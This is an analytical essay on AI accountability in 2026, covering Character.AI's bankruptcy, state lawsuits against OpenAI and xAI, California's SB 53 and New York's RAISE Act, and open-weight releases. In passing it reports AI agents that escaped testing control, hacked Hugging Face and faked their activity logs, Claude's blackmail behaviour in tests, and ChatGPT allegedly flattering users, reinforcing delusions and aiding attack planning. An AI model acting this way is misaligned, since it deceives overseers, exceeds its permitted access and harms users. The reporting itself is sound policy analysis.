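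The chat ban is the clearest case so far of outside pressure making a company withdraw a risky product from the people it was endangering. The state attorneys general were not satisfied because the limits on minors were voluntary and, in their view, incomplete.

### Lawsuits or a bad business?

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. The company's finances suggest that lawsuits were not a major cause, although its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

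Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) collects the main figures, most of them from Adams's court declaration as reported by 404 Media:

| Item | Millions of dollars per month |
|---|---|
| Spending on computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Spending on computing, 2025 | 10 |
| Spending on computing, January–August 2026 (average) | 7.0 |
| Pay and benefits, January–August 2026 (average) | 2.5 |
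| Highest revenue ever, from all sources | 5.3 |
| Loss, as of August 2026 | 8–9 |

Character.AI's revenue in its best month was about half of what it spent on computing in an average month of 2025. By 2026 it had cut costs substantially, but computing and pay still came to $9.5 million a month. Even if it had matched its best revenue every month and had no legal costs, it would have lost about $4.2 million a month. The company conceded this in its filings. According to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, but the business was unsustainable even without them.

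That isn't conclusive, because many AI companies survive losses by persuading investors to put in more money. Koebler has pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic have done this repeatedly. Character.AI raised $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion. An investor asked to cover its losses in 2026 would also have taken on unsettled lawsuits, dozens of hostile attorneys general and a product that had just lost its youngest users. The ban on open-ended chats for minors probably also reduced revenue, although teenagers may never have paid for many subscriptions.

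The company probably struggled because its business model made it dependent on new investment and the backlash made that investment harder to get. It is unclear how much harder, since there is no public account of an investor declining because of the lawsuits. Employees were also leaving, which the company attributes to doubts about its long-term viability. Those doubts could have been about the business model or the backlash.

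Character.AI also stopped building its own foundation models, the large general models on which AI products run, and began adapting open-weight models instead. It is the only company among the cases so far known to have given up model development. Adams described the change as a way to cut costs, and the company was not at the frontier, so this is weak evidence that backlash slows frontier work. It does show that a small company under financial pressure can switch to models released by other developers.

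Money mostly explains the contrast with xAI, which also faced pressure from many governments, over far more victims, and kept going. Whether pressure constrains a company seems to depend less on how careful it is than on whether someone is willing to fund it.

### The new owner

Character.AI put its chatbot up for sale, so customers did not have to find another one. On December 2 the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won its platform, brand and models with a bid of over $32 million, about 3% of Character.AI's 2023 valuation. Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026) reports that the LLC is a vehicle formed in November and owned by a New York venture fund. The buyer is not a known AI developer. A court in Delaware is due to consider the sale on December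 7 and 8.

In October, forty attorneys general warned the court that a buyer could reverse the voluntary limits on minors, and they reserved the right to challenge a sale. The company says the new owner is committed to its safety standards and that the accounts and data of under-18s will not be transferred.

This displacement is unusual because the whole product moves to a new owner at once, which puts the displacement rate close to 1. The move might still do no harm, since the new owner has seen what the lawsuits did to the previous owner and could keep every safeguard. But outsiders can't judge its safety practices yet, because it has none on record. A court order that made the limits binding on any buyer would do more for children than further bad press.

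### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI has a much better safety grade than xAI but faces similar complaints. On October 14, eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued it in separate courts. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and there are dozens of private suits, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

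The states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Similar consumer protection claims have won $942 million from Meta, so the threat is serious even for a large company.

OpenAI replied that it has protections for young users "that many other AI products lack", and that states should pursue policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". This is a milder form of the argument that backlash constrains careful developers more, and it may be partly right. ChatGPT is the AI product most Americans can name, and it has far more users than Grok or Character.AI. A developer with ten times as many users and half the rate of harm per user would have five times as many victims, and probably more lawsuits.

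But that is an effect of size, and the suits don't show that OpenAI's care or openness attracted them. It is also not obviously unfair, since there are five times as many victims, and they are real people. Pressure from the lawsuits may also have helped. In August, after Florida sued and before the eight states did, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails and parental controls. The dates alone don't show how much the lawsuits contributed.

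Politics may have influenced which attorneys general sued which companies. Seven of the eight who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans, while both who sued Musk's companies in November are Democrats. With only ten states, this could be chance, and the coalition in the Character.AI case was bipartisan. If party loyalty matters, a company's legal risk depends on its owner's political allies as well as its conduct, and a careless developer with the right allies faces somewhat less risk in about half the country.

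### Victims, and harm that outsiders can see

xAI, Character.AI and OpenAI differ in size, capability and care. What their cases have in common is people who were hurt, or whose families say they were. A woman whose photo Grok had altered could find it on X and object under her own name. The parents of a dead teenager could go to court. Neither needed the developer to publish anything.

Within weeks, journalists, two nonprofits and an independent researcher had used public posts to estimate the extent of the problem with Grok. In the earlier calculation of when a developer benefits from disclosing a fault, q is the chance that the fault comes out anyway. For Grok, q was therefore close to 1, and xAI could not have gained anything by hiding the problem.

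Visible harm also brings out facts that a company had kept private, because reporters start calling former employees and courts can order the company to hand over documents. In early February, after the images had drawn attention to xAI, The Washington Post reported the size of Grok's safety team, based on internal documents. Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI contains figures from the company's own records.

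Openness affects companies differently in these lawsuits than the reaction to Claude's blackmail results might suggest. Virginia and the eight states are suing under consumer protection laws, and a large part of their case is that the companies misled people about the safety of their products. Virginia singles out statements X made in January about changes that, it alleges, did not work as described. Reassurance that turns out to be false hurts a company in such a case. A company that has frankly described a fault is harder to accuse of deceiving people about it, though it may be easier to accuse of knowing about the fault and releasing the product anyway.

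### Risks that stay inside the laboratory

Many of the failures that worry AI safety researchers have not yet harmed anyone. The early version of Claude Opus 4 that alarmed Apollo Research never reached the public, and the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters is not known to have helped anyone make a weapon. No parent or customer could have discovered either problem.

One apparent exception is the October suits against OpenAI, which also cover its rogue agents, according to *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* (Campbell, 2026). A model's behavior during a test at an AI company can evidently end up in a complaint alongside harm to teenagers. But the best-known of those agents had broken into Hugging Face, so there was an outside victim that could have spoken up. The incidents that preceded the FTC's inquiry also had outside victims who could have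 done so. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own machines, the states would have had nothing to cite unless OpenAI or an employee had told someone.

Polls on AI and human survival show that the public cares about such risks, but people with a general worry have no particular company to be angry at. A private plaintiff needs an injury to sue over, and a state that wants to show that a company's assurances were false needs evidence that, in these cases, only the company has.

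Backlash probably doesn't penalize openness about harm to users, but it may well penalize openness about dangers inside the laboratory. xAI's silence about Grok's risks gave it no protection once the pictures were on X. The same silence would protect it quite well if a test model had tried to copy itself to another server. Unless leaks, outside evaluators or mandatory reporting reveal such a failure, the public learns of it only if the developer discloses it or it harms someone outside the company. Courts can respond after the harm when a product hurts people one at a time, because the first cases lead to safeguards for later users, but waiting for harm is a bad way to find out that a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

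## Which developers California's and New York's AI safety laws cover

A reporting law could reveal a dangerous failure inside a laboratory before it hurts anyone. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which is such a law, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois has also enacted a reporting law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

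California's and New York's AI safety laws exempt some developers and hold the rest to their own promises, which is riskier for a company that promises a lot. The argument that backlash constrains careful developers more than reckless ones would be weaker if every big developer had to publish the same things, because none of them would then stand out for being honest.

### What SB 53 requires

*California Senate Bill 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model by the computing used to train it, not by what it can do. The threshold is 10^26 operations, which would take 10,000 chips about 116 days if each performed 10^15 useful operations a second. A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates (companies that control it, that it controls, or that have the same owner) together took in more than $500 million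 in the previous calendar year.

All frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. They may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They also may not punish safety staff who report dangers to the authorities.

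Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework on ten topics, including how they recognize dangerous capabilities and how they protect unreleased models from theft. In their release reports, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how involved outside evaluators were. Every three months by default, they must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

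Only large frontier developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect the fine. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They also made the assessments of internal use confidential, though an earlier draft would have made them public.

### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She had objected that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced much of the act with text from California's law.

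New York's original RAISE Act bill covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The final version uses California's definition of a covered model instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law firm Davis Polk describes two tiers of duties, and only large developers have the heavier ones, which include publishing a framework. The revenue threshold for large developers is $500 million, as in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

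According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so being based in California doesn't exempt a company. The bigger difference from California's law is that New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the act as well as enforce it, which could make the details stricter without another vote by the legislature.

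### Who is covered

| Kind of developer | Which tests it meets | Duties in California | Maximum fine in California | New York from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory that discloses a lot, such as Anthropic | Computing and revenue | Framework, full release reports, incident reports, internal-risk summaries | $1 million per violation | Heavier duties |
| Large laboratory that publishes little, such as xAI | Computing and revenue | The same | $1 million per violation | Heavier duties |
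| Well-funded startup that trains a frontier model but has little revenue | Computing only | Short release reports, incident reports, no misleading claims about catastrophic risk | None | Lighter duties |
| Company that fine-tunes another developer's model with modest computing | Not computing | None | None | Probably none |
| Open-weight releaser | Depends on its computing and revenue | The same as for a closed developer of its size | The same as for a closed developer of its size | Depends on its size |

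The first two rows assume that these companies' newest models exceed the computing threshold, which is very likely, though developers seldom publish the figure. xAI's own revenue no longer matters much because SpaceX now owns it, and the law counts an owner's revenue.

Startups are the biggest gap in coverage. Money from investors isn't revenue, so a company that had raised $20 billion and sold nothing could train the most powerful model in the country and have to publish only the short report. If it didn't publish even that, the attorney general could not fine it under SB 53. Because size is judged by the previous year's revenue, a startup that earned $50 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

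When a company fine-tunes a model, meaning it trains an existing model further, the computing total includes the original training run, so a fine-tuned frontier model is still a frontier model. But a company is a frontier developer only if its own computing passes the threshold of 10^26 operations. If a laboratory trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and another company uses 10^24 to change the model's behavior, the second company has used only 1% of the threshold. SB 53 therefore does not apply to that company, even if the change removed the model's safeguards. Character.AI, which now adapts other developers' models, would also fall below the revenue threshold, since even a full year at its highest revenue rate would have brought in about $64 million.

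Open-weight developers get no special exemption, since the law counts making a model available for "modification" or "copying" as a release.

A customer who moves from Anthropic to xAI stays with a developer that has the same legal duties, but one who moves to a startup or a fine-tuned model may not. The lawmakers acknowledged this gap, writing that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier but that those companies' models might later pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), treats the choice of companies to cover as one of the decisions that will shape how the law works.

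### When every large developer has to publish

SB 53 now requires a large developer to publish its report on a frontier model at or before release. This would have prohibited a late report like Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, if that model was above the law's computing threshold. The law exempts models shared mainly for development or evaluation, but that exemption would be hard to apply to an "experimental" release open to the general public.

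A common duty should also make each failure less newsworthy. If readers are used to seeing every developer's failures, the harm to a company from publishing in the earlier calculation might fall from 10 to 4. A company should then publish if the chance of exposure is above one sixth (4/24), rather than one third. Companies would therefore have reason to publish some findings that the law doesn't require. The law probably wouldn't require publishing the blackmail results, since the mandatory summaries cover only catastrophic risks assessed under a company's own framework.

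California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027. This protects a developer that reports honestly from being the only one named in the news, but it also leaves customers unable to tell which developers had the accidents.

The protection has had little effect so far because few incidents qualify. A state official told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. SB 53 also did not cover the incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer.

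The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require physical injury, death or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The state evidently didn't read the fourth category as covering the Hugging Face attack. It arguably does, because the agents faked parts of their activity logs and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception.

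The incidents that set off the 2026 investigations became public mostly because companies chose to disclose them. The White House's October rule covers such incidents but carries no penalties, and California's law, which does, would still not require companies to report a similar attack.

### The risk of promising more

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own safety framework. The law lists the topics a framework must address but mostly lets the company decide what to promise.

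A developer that promises 20 safety tests before each release and completes 19 breaks the law, while one that promises 5 and completes all 5 doesn't, even though the first does almost four times as much testing. The law excuses misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it makes no such exception for failing to follow the framework.

In February 2026, within weeks of California's law taking effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first of its models that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording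 "ambiguous". The company said the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that ability.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". His criticism is fair, because OpenAI wrote the rule and could have clarified it before the release. But OpenAI was open to the accusation because it had set a specific threshold and announced that its model had crossed it. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise vaguer thresholds, which would have given the Midas Project much less basis for its accusation.

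A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In July, the Future of Life Institute found fuller frameworks but weaker promises to pause. The law could be improving the worst frameworks and weakening the best, though competition is at least as good an explanation for the weaker promises.

The small fine is another reason not to blame the law too much. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that can be fined, and it is trivial for Anthropic or Google. Bad publicity and lawsuits under other laws are likely to cost far more.

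### Enforcement so far

No fines under SB 53 appear to be public. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

SB 53 does not provide for routine inspections. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group wants stricter regulation, but its prediction follows from the law's text. Such enforcement would disadvantage well-known companies, because they have the most reporters and watchdogs reading their documents. Even though covered developers share the same duty, enforcement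 could fall mostly on one or two of these companies.

California is slowly improving its oversight of AI developers. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that set criteria for independent AI verifiers and create a registry of AI auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). But the registry isn't due until 2029, and neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom also ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of SB 1047, a broader bill he vetoed in 2024.

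California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, using the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant monitoring, then failed to follow its own policies. Florida's complaint, filed in June, also uses OpenAI's published assurances against it. It opens with a picture of an OpenAI blog post about ChatGPT's safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*.

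But California also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the state says the company then refused to give details of all the incidents. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Other companies have reported such incidents, though none is known to have had one as large as the Hugging Face attack.

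Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies together. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the developers' own warnings against them. It cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI accident. People usually want careful developers to be this frank.

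Even so, the suit is poor evidence that frankness attracts lawsuits. It also quotes Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and it names both xAI's new parent and the company with the best safety grade. If the groups win, all five defendants, none of them a startup, will have to change what they do.

### Who wanted these laws

Anthropic supported SB 53. Two months before the bill passed, the company published its own proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (Anthropic, 2025), which had many of the same provisions, including a published framework and a ban on lying about compliance. Anthropic argued that the big laboratories were already doing most of this voluntarily and that a law would prevent them from quietly stopping.

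OpenAI moved further toward supporting regulation. Its leaders opposed SB 1047, but after the Hugging Face attack they called for a stronger SB 53. The company also backed the two auditing laws and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. It may have changed its mind about the danger, or it may have preferred rules that applied to every developer while investigators were looking mainly at OpenAI.

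In 2025, a Meta spokesperson called SB 53 a positive step toward balanced regulation. xAI has been more hostile to compulsory disclosure. It sued California over a different law that requires developers to describe their training data, arguing that this information is valuable only because it is secret, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*.

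Startup investors made the main case against the law. When Newsom signed it, Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged that it made some allowance for startups, but warned that regulating how companies develop AI could drive startups out of the market and entrench the biggest companies. In October 2025, David Sacks, then AI adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry's leaders shape the rules to keep competitors out.

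The charge has a sound economic basis, because compliance costs don't grow in proportion to revenue and so take a larger share of it at smaller companies. If following the law costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in a law that makes its rivals do what it already does.

SB 53 is a poor example of capture, though, because the startups that the critics worry about pay almost none of this cost. They don't have to write a framework and don't face fines. The heavier duties apply only to a company that has trained an extremely expensive model and has more than $500 million in revenue, and $5 million is unlikely to decide whether such a company survives.

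Anthropic's proposal would have been harder on startups in one respect. It would have covered companies with revenue of around $100 million or with about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, which would include a startup that spent that much but had no sales. A critic could call this an attempt to burden young competitors, while someone worried about displacement could say it closes the most important gap.

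If the charge of regulatory capture is right and these laws entrench the leading developers, work should move toward companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, but it should move toward exempt startups if the laws burden the leaders, as the argument about backlash implies. SB 53's text slightly favors the exempt companies, but there is no public evidence that it has moved work in either direction.

### Federal preemption

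This coverage could change if the federal government overrides state law (preemption). On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies would need the courts or Congress to act.

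Supporters of preemption reasonably complain that following many different state laws is costly. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditing laws partly for this reason. The complaint is weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act because New York rewrote its law to match California's. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has suggested it as the national standard.

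SB 53 already defers to federal rules or contracts in some cases. California can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. The law also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so the Pentagon could in principle negotiate a contract that exempts a developer from parts of it.

As of mid-November, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI bill supported by both OpenAI and Anthropic, Barmann notes. A national law based on capability, as OpenAI proposes, could cover the startup on which SB 53 places lighter duties, if capability could be measured reliably. Preempting state AI safety laws without replacing them would be much worse for developers that disclose. Their rivals would no longer have to publish too, while the general consumer protection laws that states have used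 against OpenAI would probably survive.

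## Open-weight releases, from Stable Diffusion to the American models of 2026

California's law puts the same duties on open-weight and closed developers of the same size. But outside pressure affects them very differently, because a company can't change or withdraw a model that other people have already downloaded. In 2022, one open-weight release made a rival's precautions much less useful.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

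OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, on April 6, 2022, and at first gave access only to a small group of testers. The company had filtered violent and sexual pictures out of the training data. It also blocked prompts asking for such pictures and tried to stop the model from producing lifelike faces of real people. The model ran only on OpenAI's computers, so the company could watch for misuse and close accounts.

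Stability AI, a London startup, released Stable Diffusion on August 22, about four and a half months later. Researchers in Munich and at Runway, a New York company, had done much of the work on it. Anyone could download the weights and run the model on a good gaming computer. The license prohibited harmful uses. The software came with a filter that blanked out sexual images, but users could switch it off by changing a few lines of code.

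OpenAI had already begun widening access on July 20, when it started inviting a million people from its waiting list. On September 28, 37 days after Stable Diffusion came out, it dropped the list, crediting improvements in its safety systems. Competition probably affected the timing too, since the image generator Midjourney had also opened to the public that summer.

Competition drove this shift, not backlash. OpenAI restricted DALL-E 2 voluntarily, and Stability AI didn't gain its users because the public had turned on OpenAI. The case still shows how the last step of the argument can happen. OpenAI kept its filters, but from August 22 anyone could use Stable Diffusion to make the pictures that DALL-E 2 blocked, so this kind of restraint could only keep them from being made if every capable developer exercised it.

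Most people used Stable Diffusion for harmless things. But in October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that gets child abuse images removed from the web, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts judged almost 3,000 of them illegal. The charity warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then work offline, with no chance of detection. In May 2024 US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of such images.

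### Why pressure works differently on open weights

X sharply reduced the number of sexualized images Grok produced within two weeks by restricting Grok's account. Stability AI could not restrict Stable Diffusion this way once it had released the weights. It could only release a different model and hope that people moved to it, which it tried in November 2022 with Stable Diffusion 2.0. The company had removed far more sexual content from the training data than it had for earlier versions. Users complained about the results, and many stayed with version 1.5, which Runway had published a month earlier.

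Withdrawing a model doesn't work either. In December 2023 Stanford researchers found more than 1,000 confirmed child abuse images in LAION-5B, the dataset behind the early versions of Stable Diffusion. The dataset's owners took it offline, but the models trained on it stayed in circulation. Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page in August 2024, but other users uploaded copies.

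Users can also remove the safeguards. They can choose not to run a filter outside the model. If the developer trained the model to refuse, users can fine-tune it until it complies, for a tiny fraction of the original training cost.

Harm is also hard to trace to the developer that released the model. A fake nude may come from an app whose owner used a version of the model that a hobbyist had fine-tuned and a website had hosted. Each of them can blame someone else in the chain, and the victim usually cannot find out which model made the picture. Stable Diffusion's original software added an invisible watermark, but users could remove it.

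In the earlier calculation about when a company should look for faults, the chance that the harm comes out, q, can be as high for an open model as it was for Grok. But the damage to the company, D, is smaller if most of the anger goes to someone else. A company that releases open weights then has less to fear from faults it never looked for.

### Who faced consequences

Stability AI did come under some pressure. In September 2022 Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of Congress, urged the White House to act against unsafe model releases and named Stable Diffusion. The next month the company raised $101 million at a valuation of about $1 billion. Its main legal trouble was over copyright, not the harm users had done to people with the model. Artists and the photo agency Getty Images sued in early 2023 because the company had trained on their pictures.

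Hosting sites were easier to pressure. Civitai, an American site for sharing image models, had drawn years of bad press over models that imitate real people, many of which users had made to generate sexual images. In May 2025 its card processor cut it off, and the site banned models of real people the same month. By July the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of these models on Hugging Face, where users had uploaded them again. The pressure on Civitai had displaced the models to a site under less pressure.

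Makers of "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes, faced the most direct action. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites, which had attracted more than 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or no longer reachable from California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000. Meta sued a Hong Kong company that had advertised its nudify app on Facebook and Instagram.

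These are real results, and it's reasonable to go first after people who built businesses on making fake nude images of strangers. Their websites, advertisements and payment accounts gave officials and companies something to shut down. A person running the model at home has none of these, and the developers of the underlying models were not defendants in the San Francisco case. xAI, which kept its model on its own servers, has faced far more official pressure over sexual images than Stability AI has.

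### SB 1047

California's legislature tried to make developers responsible before any harm occurred. SB 1047, which it passed in August 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The bill would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut down the models they controlled. Developers would also have needed to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

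Open-weight developers objected most to SB 1047's treatment of modified models. If someone spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, the original developer would still have been responsible for taking reasonable care over the result. If Meta spent $200 million training an open model, for example, it would have had to guard before release against a stranger spending $50,000 to remove the model's safeguards. SB 53 has no such rule.

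Meta argued that this would deter open releases, because no developer can foresee what strangers will do with a model. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill, and Y Combinator, which funds startups, opposed it in a letter that about 140 founders signed. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that it would damage open-source work and university research.

The bill posed little direct risk to the founders, since a startup could train a model for $90 million without being covered. Their better argument was that it could hurt them indirectly, because many startups build on models that larger companies give away and would have lost that supply if Meta had stopped releasing its models. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, partly accommodated the critics by limiting the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control and adding the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning.

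Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He wrote that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might prove equally dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The open-weight developers' main complaint was different. OpenAI and Google had also opposed the bill, while Anthropic had concluded that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Open-weight developers and startups supplied much of the public opposition, but for these reasons we can't attribute the veto to them alone.

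The outcome still favored them. SB 1047 had no revenue test, so it would have largely closed the gap that SB 53 leaves for well-funded startups with few sales.

Open weights still had powerful supporters in 2026. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM were among the companies that endorsed them in a letter (Combs, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models*). According to Mozilla, which also favors open models, Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it (*The State of Open Source AI*, 2026).

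### The strongest open models outside China

Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. Only a few American and European developers come close, most of them only recently. Meta released Muse Spark Open on October 15, 2026. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models himself, calls it the strongest American open model "by quite some margin" in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026). By his count, more than 20 Chinese open models were better than any Western one until that month.

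The French company Mistral announced Large 4 the same week. The Nvidia-backed startup Reflection had unveiled its first open model, Beam, on October 5 (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2*). Neither company had published its model's weights when Lambert wrote on October 17.

Earlier in the year, Nvidia had released Nemotron 3 Ultra and the startup Thinking Machines Lab had released Inkling. But 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, which summarizes a review by Hugging Face, reports that most large American open models from the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Adapting a model takes much less skill and money than training one from scratch, so most of these developers could not take over frontier work.

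OpenAI and Google also publish open weights, though not for their best models. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as the company could make it in biology and hacking, which is the right kind of test for a model whose safeguards users can remove. OpenAI concluded that even this version fell short of its "high" risk level.

### How far behind they are

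| Measure | Lag of the best open models behind the best closed ones | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Composite ranking by AI World | 2–5 months | Hugging Face's autumn report |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks | About 4 months on average | Mozilla |
| Length of task a model can finish, using METR's data | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |

The first figure comes from 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's report. The third relies on METR's estimates of how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Mozilla calculates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can. When the best closed model manages 12-hour tasks, the best open one manages tasks of about 7 hours.

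Mozilla also finds that open models double faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the gap would disappear in about 11 months. That probably won't happen, because copying a leader is easier than taking the lead, and open developers should slow down as they run out of things to copy.

Some gaps are also larger than the averages suggest. In Mozilla's test of finding several facts in a document of a million tokens (word fragments), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. On professional tasks that experts graded, Claude Fable 5 was 92 points ahead of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a scale borrowed from chess ratings. That is a clear but not overwhelming lead, meaning Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons.

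These figures all describe the leading open models, which are Chinese, and American ones are further behind. Muse Spark Open scored 39 on a ranking of open models by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the two best Chinese models scored 46 and 45, according to 智东西's *刚刚，美国最强开源模型发布！放中国只能排第七？* (2026). Lambert places Muse Spark Open above a Chinese model from June and below one from mid-July, so it came out roughly three to four months after its Chinese equivalents. The Chinese models trail the closed ones by two to five months, which puts Muse Spark Open about five to nine months behind the closed models. This estimate is rough because it adds lags from different benchmarks.

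### Could they take over frontier work?

Because of that lag, American open-weight developers are poorly placed to take over frontier work from a company like Anthropic. OpenAI, Google or another closed rival would be ready much sooner.

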